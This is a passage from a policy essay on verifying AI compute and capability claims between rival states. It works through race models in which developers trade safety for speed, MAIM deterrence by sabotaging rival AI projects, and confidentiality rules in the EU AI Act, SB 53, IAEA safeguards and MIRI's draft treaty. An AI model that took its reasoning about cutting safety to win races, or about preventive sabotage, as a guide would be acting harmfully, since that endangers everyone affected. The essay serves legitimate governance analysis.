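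Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore the rest isn't enough. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory came close to this standard because it was designed to check one thing about each missile. Nobody has shown that a large data centre could meet it, and Daley expects filterability to slow the loop but not stop it.

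### What a perfect proof would fix

Coe and Vaynman also mention a neutral monitor that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. They say this would in principle remove the trade-off, but that states may not trust the monitor, as Iraq had reason not to. A zero-knowledge proof needs no such trust. If a proof in the example caught 95 percent of attempts to arm and taught A nothing about how to fight B, any deal that gave B between 39 and 45 points would hold, a much wider range than limited inspections allowed.

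In 1932, a proof like this would have let Britain show that its stocks were below some generous ceiling without revealing to France or Germany that its stores were nearly empty.

A cryptographic proof would have been less useful to Saddam Hussein. Such a proof is a calculation on recorded data, and no record can establish that nobody has hidden anything in a palace, so someone has to go in and look. Similarly, a proof about a declared data centre gives no information about an undeclared one, so an agreement might still need the intrusive searches that states fear most.

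If Saddam really was bluffing Iran, even a perfect proof that Iraq had no chemical weapons would have harmed him. Suppose Iran thought there was a 50 percent chance that Iraq had them, and expected to gain 10 points by attacking a disarmed Iraq and lose 20 by attacking an armed one. Attacking then had an expected loss of 5 points, so Iran did not attack. The proof would have changed that to a gain of 10 and removed Iran's reason not to attack, even if it revealed nothing about any base or palace in the country.

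Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this danger by assumption. Each state knows how strong the other is, and A finds out immediately if B succeeds in arming. B can't bluff, so A never learns anything it can use from a verdict that B is unarmed. This is why a neutral monitor seems to solve the whole problem in their theory, and why that conclusion doesn't apply to states that rely on being overestimated.

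A loose threshold can sometimes protect such a state, as it would have protected Britain. Iraq didn't have that option, because it had to show that it had no banned weapons. Under an AI agreement with a loose threshold, a state that is falling behind could prove that its training runs stay below 10^27 operations and still let rivals believe that it has a very large one under way. If the agreement banned all large runs, the state would have to prove that it had none.

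## Whether rivals are safer knowing each other's AI capabilities

A state that is falling behind may want its rivals to overestimate it, but this may lead them to speed up their own programmes. In the late 1950s the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the US learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly disclosed its real strength. That is possible, but the US kept building missiles after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

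### The case for transparency

Two states can go to war because both expect to win. Suppose they dispute something worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 15. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 55 points from a war, and no division of 100 points can give both of them that much. If both knew their chances were even, each would expect only 35, and both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 35 to fighting.

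Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI makes such misjudgments more likely, because it is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If they are right, proof that China has no very large training run under way would remove one of the main American arguments for hurrying. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US to work on the atomic bomb, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

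In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states don't know how advanced their rivals' AI is. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself a danger, because competitors neglect safety to stay ahead. His objection doesn't weaken her argument for transparency, unless competition also makes developers more secretive.

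Transparency can also make promises of restraint more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the US could convince other states that it wouldn't "trample" them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is very hard if those states are sure that the US will gain such an advantage and abuse it. If they are unsure, even partial reassurance might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a preventive war. A verified claim could provide some of that reassurance, for example by showing that a state isn't training a kind of model it promised not to train, though it can't show what the state will do in the future.

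### The case for ambiguity

In *Transparency and Strategic Stability* (2012), the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton complains that few people ask whether transparency is desirable. He argues that while states still rely on nuclear deterrence, more openness could set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely.

The weaker side usually has more reason to hide its forces, because an enemy that can locate its few missiles might destroy them all in a first strike. According to a book chapter from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Soviet Union became less interested in secrecy as a deterrent once its nuclear forces were comparable to America's. A state whose AI programme depends on one data centre is in the position the Soviet Union was in before it caught up.

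A state that is ahead may also want to hide its lead if rivals could still catch up or attack before it grows. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons from the 1970s on. Its neighbours didn't know how far behind they were, and no regional race followed.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that even the stronger side can benefit from not knowing whether its rival is armed. In its model, a big power, A, decides whether to attack a small power, B, which can secretly try to acquire advanced weapons. B also decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. B doesn't know whether A is a dove that doesn't want to attack, a hawk that attacks even if B is armed, or an opportunist that attacks if it thinks B is probably unarmed.

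Suppose A has a 50 percent chance of being a dove, a 40 percent chance of being an opportunist and a 10 percent chance of being a hawk. If A attacks, B loses 100 points if it is unarmed and 60 if it is armed. B loses 8 points whenever it tries to arm, and the attempt works half the time.

If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed B faces a 50 percent chance of attack and an armed B only 10 percent. B expects to lose 50 points if it doesn't try to arm, and

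8 + ½ × (0.1 × 60) + ½ × (0.5 × 100) = 36

points if it does, so it tries.

If B admits no inspectors, its weapons can't deter A, because A can't see them. They can only reduce the damage from an attack by 40 points. An attempt to arm succeeds half the time, so when the chance of an attack is q, trying saves B ½ × 40 × q = 20q points on average. That exceeds the 8 points B gives up by trying only if q is above 40 percent. If the opportunists' possible gains are evenly spread and there is almost no chance that B is reckless, B tries to arm half the time and A attacks 40 percent of the time. The chance that B is armed falls from 50 percent to 25 percent.

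This leaves B worse off in the example. It now expects to lose 40 points, because some opportunists attack without knowing that it is armed, and the overall chance of an attack rises from 30 percent to 40 percent. B would gain if the numbers were slightly different. For example, if trying to arm took away 6.5 points, B would expect to lose 32.5 points with ambiguity and 34.5 with inspections.

In the model, doves and hawks always prefer ambiguity. They have already decided whether to attack, so they can't use what inspections would reveal, and they want B to have as little reason to arm as possible. Only opportunists may want inspections, because they would attack if they learned that B was unarmed. In a version where A can demand inspections, only opportunists do. By the same logic, a state asked to prove how advanced its AI is should consider what the other side would do if it learned that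 the AI was not very advanced.

An armed B stays silent, although the unraveling argument predicts that it would prove it is armed, because A might attack if B displayed its weapons openly. There is a small chance that B is a reckless government that might pass weapons to terrorists, and A would take an open display as a sign of recklessness.

The model fits AI only in part. It assumes that A can't tell whether B is trying to arm, but satellites can see large data centres. It also assumes that hidden weapons are useful in a war. That may be true of AI for cyberattacks, but a state that wants AI for prestige or exports has to show what the AI can do. The model's lesson for AI is that a lagging state may feel less need to race while its rivals are unsure how far behind it is.

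### A race between safety and speed

A verdict can also change how carefully developers work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

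The winning team's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, everyone's capability is public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its own AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It prefers to lose if

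(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the other team would overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5, the gap decides the risk:

| Gap between the teams | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

If the gap is 0.1 and the leader's safety is 0.2, the second team could win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.1. It gains nothing by doing so, because it gets 0.1 (half of the leader's 0.2) by letting the leader win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.4, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.2 it would get by losing.

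Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which the teams know less. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, it doesn't know even that, which they consider close to the real situation in AI research at the time. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everything is public |
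|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Full enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A larger μ means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. Armstrong and colleagues call their result the curse of too much information. Ignorance is safest in both rows, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in the second row. When capabilities are private, teams with low capability take most of the risks, and a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. Strong teams take risks too when capabilities are public and they can see that their rival is close behind or ahead.

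### Races that luck can decide

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and over 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

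The effect is clearest for two states that know they are equal. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so it gains mεes/4. But it wins half the time anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/2. The two effects balance at

s = 2/(m × e),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.5, both states are perfectly safe up to m = 4. They choose a safety of 0.4 at m = 10 and only 0.1 at m = 40. So in a race with enough luck, even rivals that know they are level don't cut corners, because the small gain in their chances isn't worth the added risk of disaster.

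Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states are always at least as safe when they know nothing as when each knows its own capability. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on m. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private knowledge is riskier below m = 6 and public knowledge is riskier above it. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent. Which kind of knowledge is riskier also depends on the other settings. With the same enmity and μ but no luck, Armstrong's formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49 percent under both private and public knowledge.

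Private knowledge is dangerous in less decisive races because a state that fears it is behind cuts corners even when its rival is far behind too, or far ahead. If capabilities were public, both states would see that the gap is too large to justify the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race, and the opposite danger with the space race. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in full public view, and the US rushed to launch its own within four months. These cases show how the mechanisms might work, but about one case per prediction isn't enough to confirm the model.

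A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US and Britain had a much clearer idea of what building one would require, and American scientists had begun to conceal their work. AI may be changing in the same way. OpenAI now predicts what its models will be able to do at a given loss, and developers who can do this have a better idea of how much a small lead matters. If so, disclosures that made the race safer a few years ago could now make it more dangerous.

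Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause the disaster. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and the risk rises in all three cases. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### What a threshold verdict would change

A proof that a developer is above or below some capability threshold doesn't reveal its exact capability, and it can be more dangerous than revealing either the exact capability or nothing. For example, with moderate enmity between two developers who each know only their own capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent before both prove that they are above 0.5.

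In the Armstrong model only the difference between capabilities matters, so this has the same effect as halving the range of possible capabilities. A developer's safety depends on how far it is above the lowest capability its rival might have:

s = (c − lowest possible capability) / (1 + e).

Before the two verdicts, a developer with a capability of 0.8 would have chosen a safety level of 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. Afterward it chooses 0.3/1.5, or 0.20, because it now knows that its rival is not far behind. The chance of disaster rises from 56 percent to 78 percent. If full disclosure then revealed the exact gap in capability, the chance would fall to 67 percent on average.

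Verdicts that put the developers on opposite sides of the threshold are more reassuring, because the average gap between them rises from 0.33 to 0.5 and the leader can be more careful. When luck plays a large enough part in the race, even two verdicts on the same side would do little harm. At m = 4, two developers that knew they were exactly level would still choose full safety.

In this model, the most dangerous threshold is therefore one that only the leading developers have passed, because when they prove they have passed it, they learn that they are close to each other. Safety agreements are also most likely to use this kind of threshold, because regulators worry most about the newest capabilities.

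Both models leave out changes in the lead, because each developer chooses its safety only once. If claims were repeated, a leader could watch a rival pass one threshold after another and cut its precautions as the gap closed. A laggard could also use proof that a capability exists to direct its own research, which would close the gap faster. In the models, the laggard can only speed up or accept defeat, whereas a real state might try to sabotage the leader.

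### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each state knows this, so in theory none makes the attempt.

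Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to strike back after an attack, a state under MAIM acts first, based on what it believes a rival is about to achieve. MAIM therefore depends on states knowing enough about each other's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency, including inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a project complies.

Such a verdict could prevent sabotage or cause it. Suppose that a rival's dominance would cost a state 100 points, and that sabotage always works but costs 30 points in retaliation and escalation. The state should sabotage the rival if it thinks the chance that the rival is making a bid for dominance is above 30 percent. A proof then settles the question:

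| State's estimate before the proof | Chance of sabotage without the proof | Chance of sabotage with the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |

A state frightened enough to attack without proof will usually learn from the proof that it has no reason to. A calmer state would do nothing without proof, but will attack if the proof shows that its rival has crossed the line. This assumes that having to provide proof doesn't change the rival's behaviour. Supporters of MAIM would reply that a rival may never cross the line if it has to prove its compliance and expects sabotage if it can't.

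Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that. They argue that stopping a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state might as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that even a determined state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the state's intentions to others.

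Jason Ross Arnold raises another objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). States can watch chips, data centres and computing power, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data may matter just as much. The US might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or it might miss a new model architecture until it was too late.

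Verified claims about compute would help more with the first mistake than with the second. China could prove that the chips were running existing models, but proof that its training runs were small wouldn't rule out more efficient methods.

Arnold also describes how each side's fear of attack could increase the other's. A state close to superintelligence expects an attack, so it considers attacking first, and its rival knows this. A verified "yes" could make that worse. While the rival has only rumours, the leader can hope that it will wait for better evidence, but once both have seen the proof, neither can expect the other to wait.

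A quarterly verdict might also come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis, a critic they quote, argues that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years, and that states could set an earlier red line if necessary.

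MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that states may be unable to monitor such red lines, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a standoff as stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Verified notice would let each side see the other's projects but not sabotage them. A state that learns of a rival's progress and can't sabotage it may conclude that its only choices are to give in or to use force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers learned to protect their projects against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the deterrent would rest on threats of missile strikes alone.

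Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates them, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces them. They also defend a limited kind of ambiguity. A state could be open about its AI projects but vague about what it would do if a rival crossed a line. American generals have taken a similar approach to cyberattacks, indicating that a sufficiently destructive one could bring a nuclear response without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be.

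Other analysts would rather make rivals less afraid of falling behind. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. In the sabotage example, if better defences cut the harm of a rival's dominance from 100 points to 40, a state would have to be more than 75 percent sure before it attacked. It would still attack after a proven "yes" unless its defences cut the harm below 30 points.

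### What each side says about disclosure

American officials have been more willing to boast about AI than to prove their claims. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". Rivals can't check such a general claim, and they can't learn from it the size of the lead, which is what matters in Armstrong's model. The US is also unsure what China can do. Arnold cites a report that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model.

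American analysts disagree about how much a state should reveal about its AI. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Kreps, lists two conflicting ways to avert an attack: a state can hide its AI facilities so that nobody can hit them, or reassure its rivals by being open about them. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. James Fearon argues in that collection that even with very advanced AI, a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power wouldn't be safe. If he is right, a proof that corrected an exaggerated fear of a rival's AI could prevent a war started over that fear.

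Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower kind of openness. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" and agree on watermarks, separate hardware or safety protocols that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. A rival could then recognise a military system without learning everything it can do.

Arnold expects the Chinese government to understate its progress, and perhaps to spread false information, so that the US has no reason to sabotage it. He cites no Chinese official or document for this, so it is an American's guess about what would be rational. Chinese developers, however, increasingly publish their models' weights, which lets anyone measure what those models can do. But a published model sets only a lower limit on its developer's abilities, because the developer may have a better one that it hasn't released.

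## Deciding whether a verdict is too sensitive and who may learn it

The same verdict can reassure one government, tempt another to attack and tell a third nothing new. Whether it is too sensitive therefore depends on who would receive it. For each recipient, one can compare two quantities:

H = the harm the recipient could do with the verdict, minus the harm it could do without it

A = the assurance lost if the recipient doesn't get the verdict

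The verdict is too sensitive for that recipient if H is greater than A.

Suppose a treaty partner that doesn't hear the verdict has a 10 percent chance of leaving the treaty, which would be a 50-point loss for the developer's country. If hearing the verdict removes that risk, A is 5 points. If there is a 25 percent chance that the partner will use the verdict to do 8 points of harm, H is 2 points, so the country should tell its partner. Publishing the verdict might add 1 point of assurance but let criminals and other states do 3 more points of harm, so the country should tell nobody else.

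H can be negative, since a rival that learns there is no giant training run may slow its own programme.

A developer that applied this test to its own verdicts would often find them too sensitive, because it bears the harm while others get most of the assurance. If it also decided after seeing the answer, its refusals to share a verdict would reveal that answer. The parties should therefore decide whether verdicts on each type of claim are too sensitive before anyone knows the result, and they should count the harm from a "no" as well as from a "yes".

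Nobody can measure H precisely, but it depends mainly on what the recipient already knows, what the recipient could do with the answer, and how soon the answer becomes outdated. If H is too high, a coarser claim may give almost the same assurance.

### Compute bounds, capabilities and training runs

If rivals are already 99 percent sure that a developer's largest run used less than 10^27 operations, the developer can safely prove this to everyone. The proof gives rivals about 0.01 bits of information, and a treaty that forbids larger runs requires such a proof.

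The developer shouldn't publish proof of a bound of 10^25 if, as in the earlier example, rivals believe that its model's skills take five times as much compute. A bound of 10^26 would reveal far less, and if a law really requires the lower bound, a regulator can receive that proof in confidence. The secret would also lose its value in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the rest of the industry would catch up with a fivefold gain in

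log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5 years.

Proof that a model has passed a capability threshold is harmless to publish if models already on sale passed it a year ago. It is too sensitive to publish if the model is the first that can break into well-defended networks, because competitors would learn that such a model is possible and thieves would learn who has it. That information stays useful until someone else demonstrates the same skill. The agency responsible for protecting those networks should still learn the result, so that it can use that time to repair them.

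Other parties may need to know only whether the developer took the precautions that the threshold requires, not whether the model passed it. The developer can then prove that the model is below the threshold or the required safeguards are in place. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to prove "A or B" without revealing which is true. Every compliant developer can give this proof, so a rival that already expected compliance learns nothing about the model. However, some safeguards, such as new guards around a data centre, are visible from outside. The developer also needs a capability test that a program can score or an evaluator that others trust.

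News that a training run is under way does little harm if the rival was already 90 percent sure of it from satellite pictures and had decided not to act. The same news is too sensitive if the run depends on one data centre and has 85 days to go, and the rival would sabotage the run if it were sure. Delaying the report until the run ends would avoid the risk of sabotage, but the report would then be useless to a verifier that has to stop forbidden runs.

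### Four audiences

| Who receives the verdict | What the arrangement is good for | What rivals still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Anyone can hold the developer to its claim | The verdict, permanently |
| The treaty parties | Each government can judge compliance itself | The verdict, if the rivals are parties |
| An international body that reports only breaches | States can avoid exchanging evidence directly | Compliance, from the body's silence |
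| A domestic regulator | It can enforce national law | Whatever its public actions give away |

Publication can't be undone, so it suits verdicts that would do little harm even years later, when rivals have more to combine them with.

Sharing with treaty parties becomes riskier as their number grows. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU backs an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. If all 22 governments received a verdict and each had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, there would be a 68 percent chance of at least one leak. With two governments, the chance would be 10 percent. (Washington opposes international regulation of AI, so such a body may have to start without the US.)

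An international body could receive all the evidence and speak up only when it finds a breach. This sounds more discreet than announcing that a developer has complied, but often it isn't. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is breaking a limit, and the body catches 90 percent of violations and raises no false alarms. If the deadline for a report passes in silence, the rival's estimate falls to

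(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent.

A public statement that the developer had passed the same check would have led to the same estimate.

The body's silence reveals less if rivals don't know whether it carried out a check. If they think there was only a 50 percent chance of one, silence lowers their estimate of the chance of a breach from 20 to 12 percent. But the same uncertainty makes silence less reassuring to the developer's treaty partners. Reporting only breaches can protect the evidence and the dates of checks, but it can't prove compliance to a partner while hiding it from a rival, because both receive the same silence.

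A domestic regulator can choose to tell foreign rivals nothing, but then it gives them no assurance. China, for example, would have little reason to accept a US agency's word that American developers are staying under a limit. A regulator also can't enforce the law entirely in secret, because withdrawing a model from sale shows everyone that something was wrong with it.

### Notification and the public list in the EU

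The EU AI Act uses several of these audiences. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's compute before they start a large pre-training run, so the two-week period for reporting a model above the 10^25 threshold can begin before the run does. The Commission can therefore learn of the run months before the public. Authorities can also ask for documents on the model's architecture, training process and energy use. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an unofficial copy of the law, confidentiality duties cover what developers of the most powerful models hand over, including trade secrets. However, the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements.

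Companies that build products on a model receive less, but their documentation still includes technical specifications such as the architecture and parameters, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A competitor that buys access to the model might qualify for this documentation. The public gets a summary of the training content.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). The law sets no date for the first list. The Commission's page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, doesn't link to a list, so it is unclear whether one has been published. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September the Commission declined to say even which model versions were available in the EU.

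For a model already on sale, an entry on the list would usually reveal little, since outsiders can often guess that a leading model used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, according to an internal document, the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria. Most entries would probably rest on the compute threshold, so rivals could infer from an entry that the model had exceeded it.

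The number of entries might reveal more. The Commission counts all versions a developer makes from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the developer sells them under different names. If the list followed this definition, two releases under one entry would show rivals that the developer had improved its product without a new pre-training run. Outsiders had to infer something similar about OpenAI from its loss curve. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require technical details that aren't public.

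Removing an entry could reveal just as much. A developer can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones, even though it exceeded the threshold. If the Commission accepted this after listing the model, rivals would learn from the removal that a large training run had produced a disappointing result. The Commission could avoid this by deciding on such objections before it lists a model.

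Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules by demanding information and access to models, imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover, and having models withdrawn. It prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its silence about a developer is therefore harder to interpret than silence from a body that reports every breach, because the Commission and the developer may be discussing a problem in private.

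The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that the Commission didn't publish the full list. Sending requests to so many developers reveals little about any one of them, whereas a single recipient would have been marked as a suspect.

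Huxiu also points out that the Act's definition leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service that the developer sells in the EU. But the rules may not cover a model that stays in the laboratory, so the Commission might never receive the most sensitive verdict, that an unreleased model has a dangerous skill.

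### Redactions and confidential reports in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fills part of this gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. By default they send one every three months, so a summary's arrival doesn't suggest that anything has happened. Only staff who need the information may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

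SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety documents, but lets them remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules make abuse easier to detect later, but the description can itself reveal information. A developer that publishes its biological test results for three models and removes them for the fourth, citing national security, has told its rivals roughly what the fourth can do. Removing those results every time would reveal less, as with a Glomar response.

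The developer first decides what to remove, although it also has the most to gain from secrecy. The state can then check that decision against the full text. This is a reasonable compromise for a regulator with legal powers over the developer, but a foreign government couldn't rely on it.

After considering the risks, the state may share the confidential reports with its legislature, its governor and the federal government. From 2027, it must also publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with the data combined and the names removed. Because there are so few large developers, rivals may still be able to guess which one had an incident.

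### Confidentiality in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's standard agreement with the states it inspects, which MIRI's draft treaty quotes as a precedent, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not give other states information from its inspections, except for specific facts that its Board of Governors needs. A state can also keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises and let inspectors read it there.

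The IAEA's board consists of 35 governments, usually including those of the US, Russia and China, so when a serious dispute reaches the board, a state's rivals receive evidence about it. The agency's confidential reports on Iran go to the board every few months, and news agencies often quote them the same day. Confidentiality therefore protects a state best while inspectors find nothing wrong.

The IAEA reports compliance as well as breaches. Each year it publishes its overall conclusions and names the states where it is satisfied that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This does little harm, because most of those states want the world to know that they have no nuclear weapons programme. An AI developer that proves it stayed under a compute bound may be much less eager for others to know.

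### A draft treaty with no filter

MIRI's draft treaty would give the two main rivals much more direct access to the evidence. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22, a threshold that 16 Nvidia H100 chips could reach in one to three weeks. Before a run that needs approval can start, its developer must give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data, and inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run. Every 90 days, each country also submits a register of its chip clusters with their locations, sizes and, where available, serial numbers.

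The technical body then passes everything it receives or produces to the US and China. The draft states that the body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC".

MIRI argues that neither country would rely on someone else's conclusions for its security. Each would want to analyse the evidence itself and compare it with its own intelligence, and two independent analyses are more likely to catch a violation than one. A filter might remove a detail that only an intelligence service would recognise as suspicious. Equal access to the evidence also makes it less valuable to plant a spy in the technical body, and it lets both countries avoid revealing what they are looking for, as open telemetry did under START.

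The main objection is that nothing would then keep each rival from learning the other's secrets. The draft also lets countries use cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force against facilities used to develop superintelligence. They could use a register of chips to find targets. MIRI wants chips to be easy to disable if a country breaks the treaty, but they would be just as easy to attack for other reasons. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, a country that fears such an attack might refuse to sign. If the treaty collapsed, each side would still have what it had learned about the other.

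The strength of this objection depends on what each rival already knows. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to know where the large data centres are, so the register would add little about those. It would add more about smaller clusters, though each is a less valuable target. Training code, unlike a large data centre, can't be observed by satellite. Inspectors are not allowed to take data or storage devices off the site, but they can remember useful ideas they come across there.

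The ban itself reduces the harm, because its limit of 10^24 operations is less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, and monitored runs may use only approved techniques. News of a permitted run would therefore give a rival little reason to hurry or attack. The same notice and code would be far more valuable under a treaty that let frontier training continue up to a high ceiling, so the sharing rule is easier to defend as part of a ban than as a model for looser agreements.

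The draft is inconsistent even within the ban. Inspectors who visit a suspicious site may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and reports on interviews with researchers must keep as much as possible confidential. Yet the sharing rule covers inspection results without exception. The technical body can also demand copies of a model during and after training. One article bars countries from accessing models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, but the sharing rule, read literally, would send those copies to both Washington and Beijing. Negotiators would have to state which clause prevails, and could limit unfiltered sharing to chip counts and compute totals while keeping code and model weights at the site.
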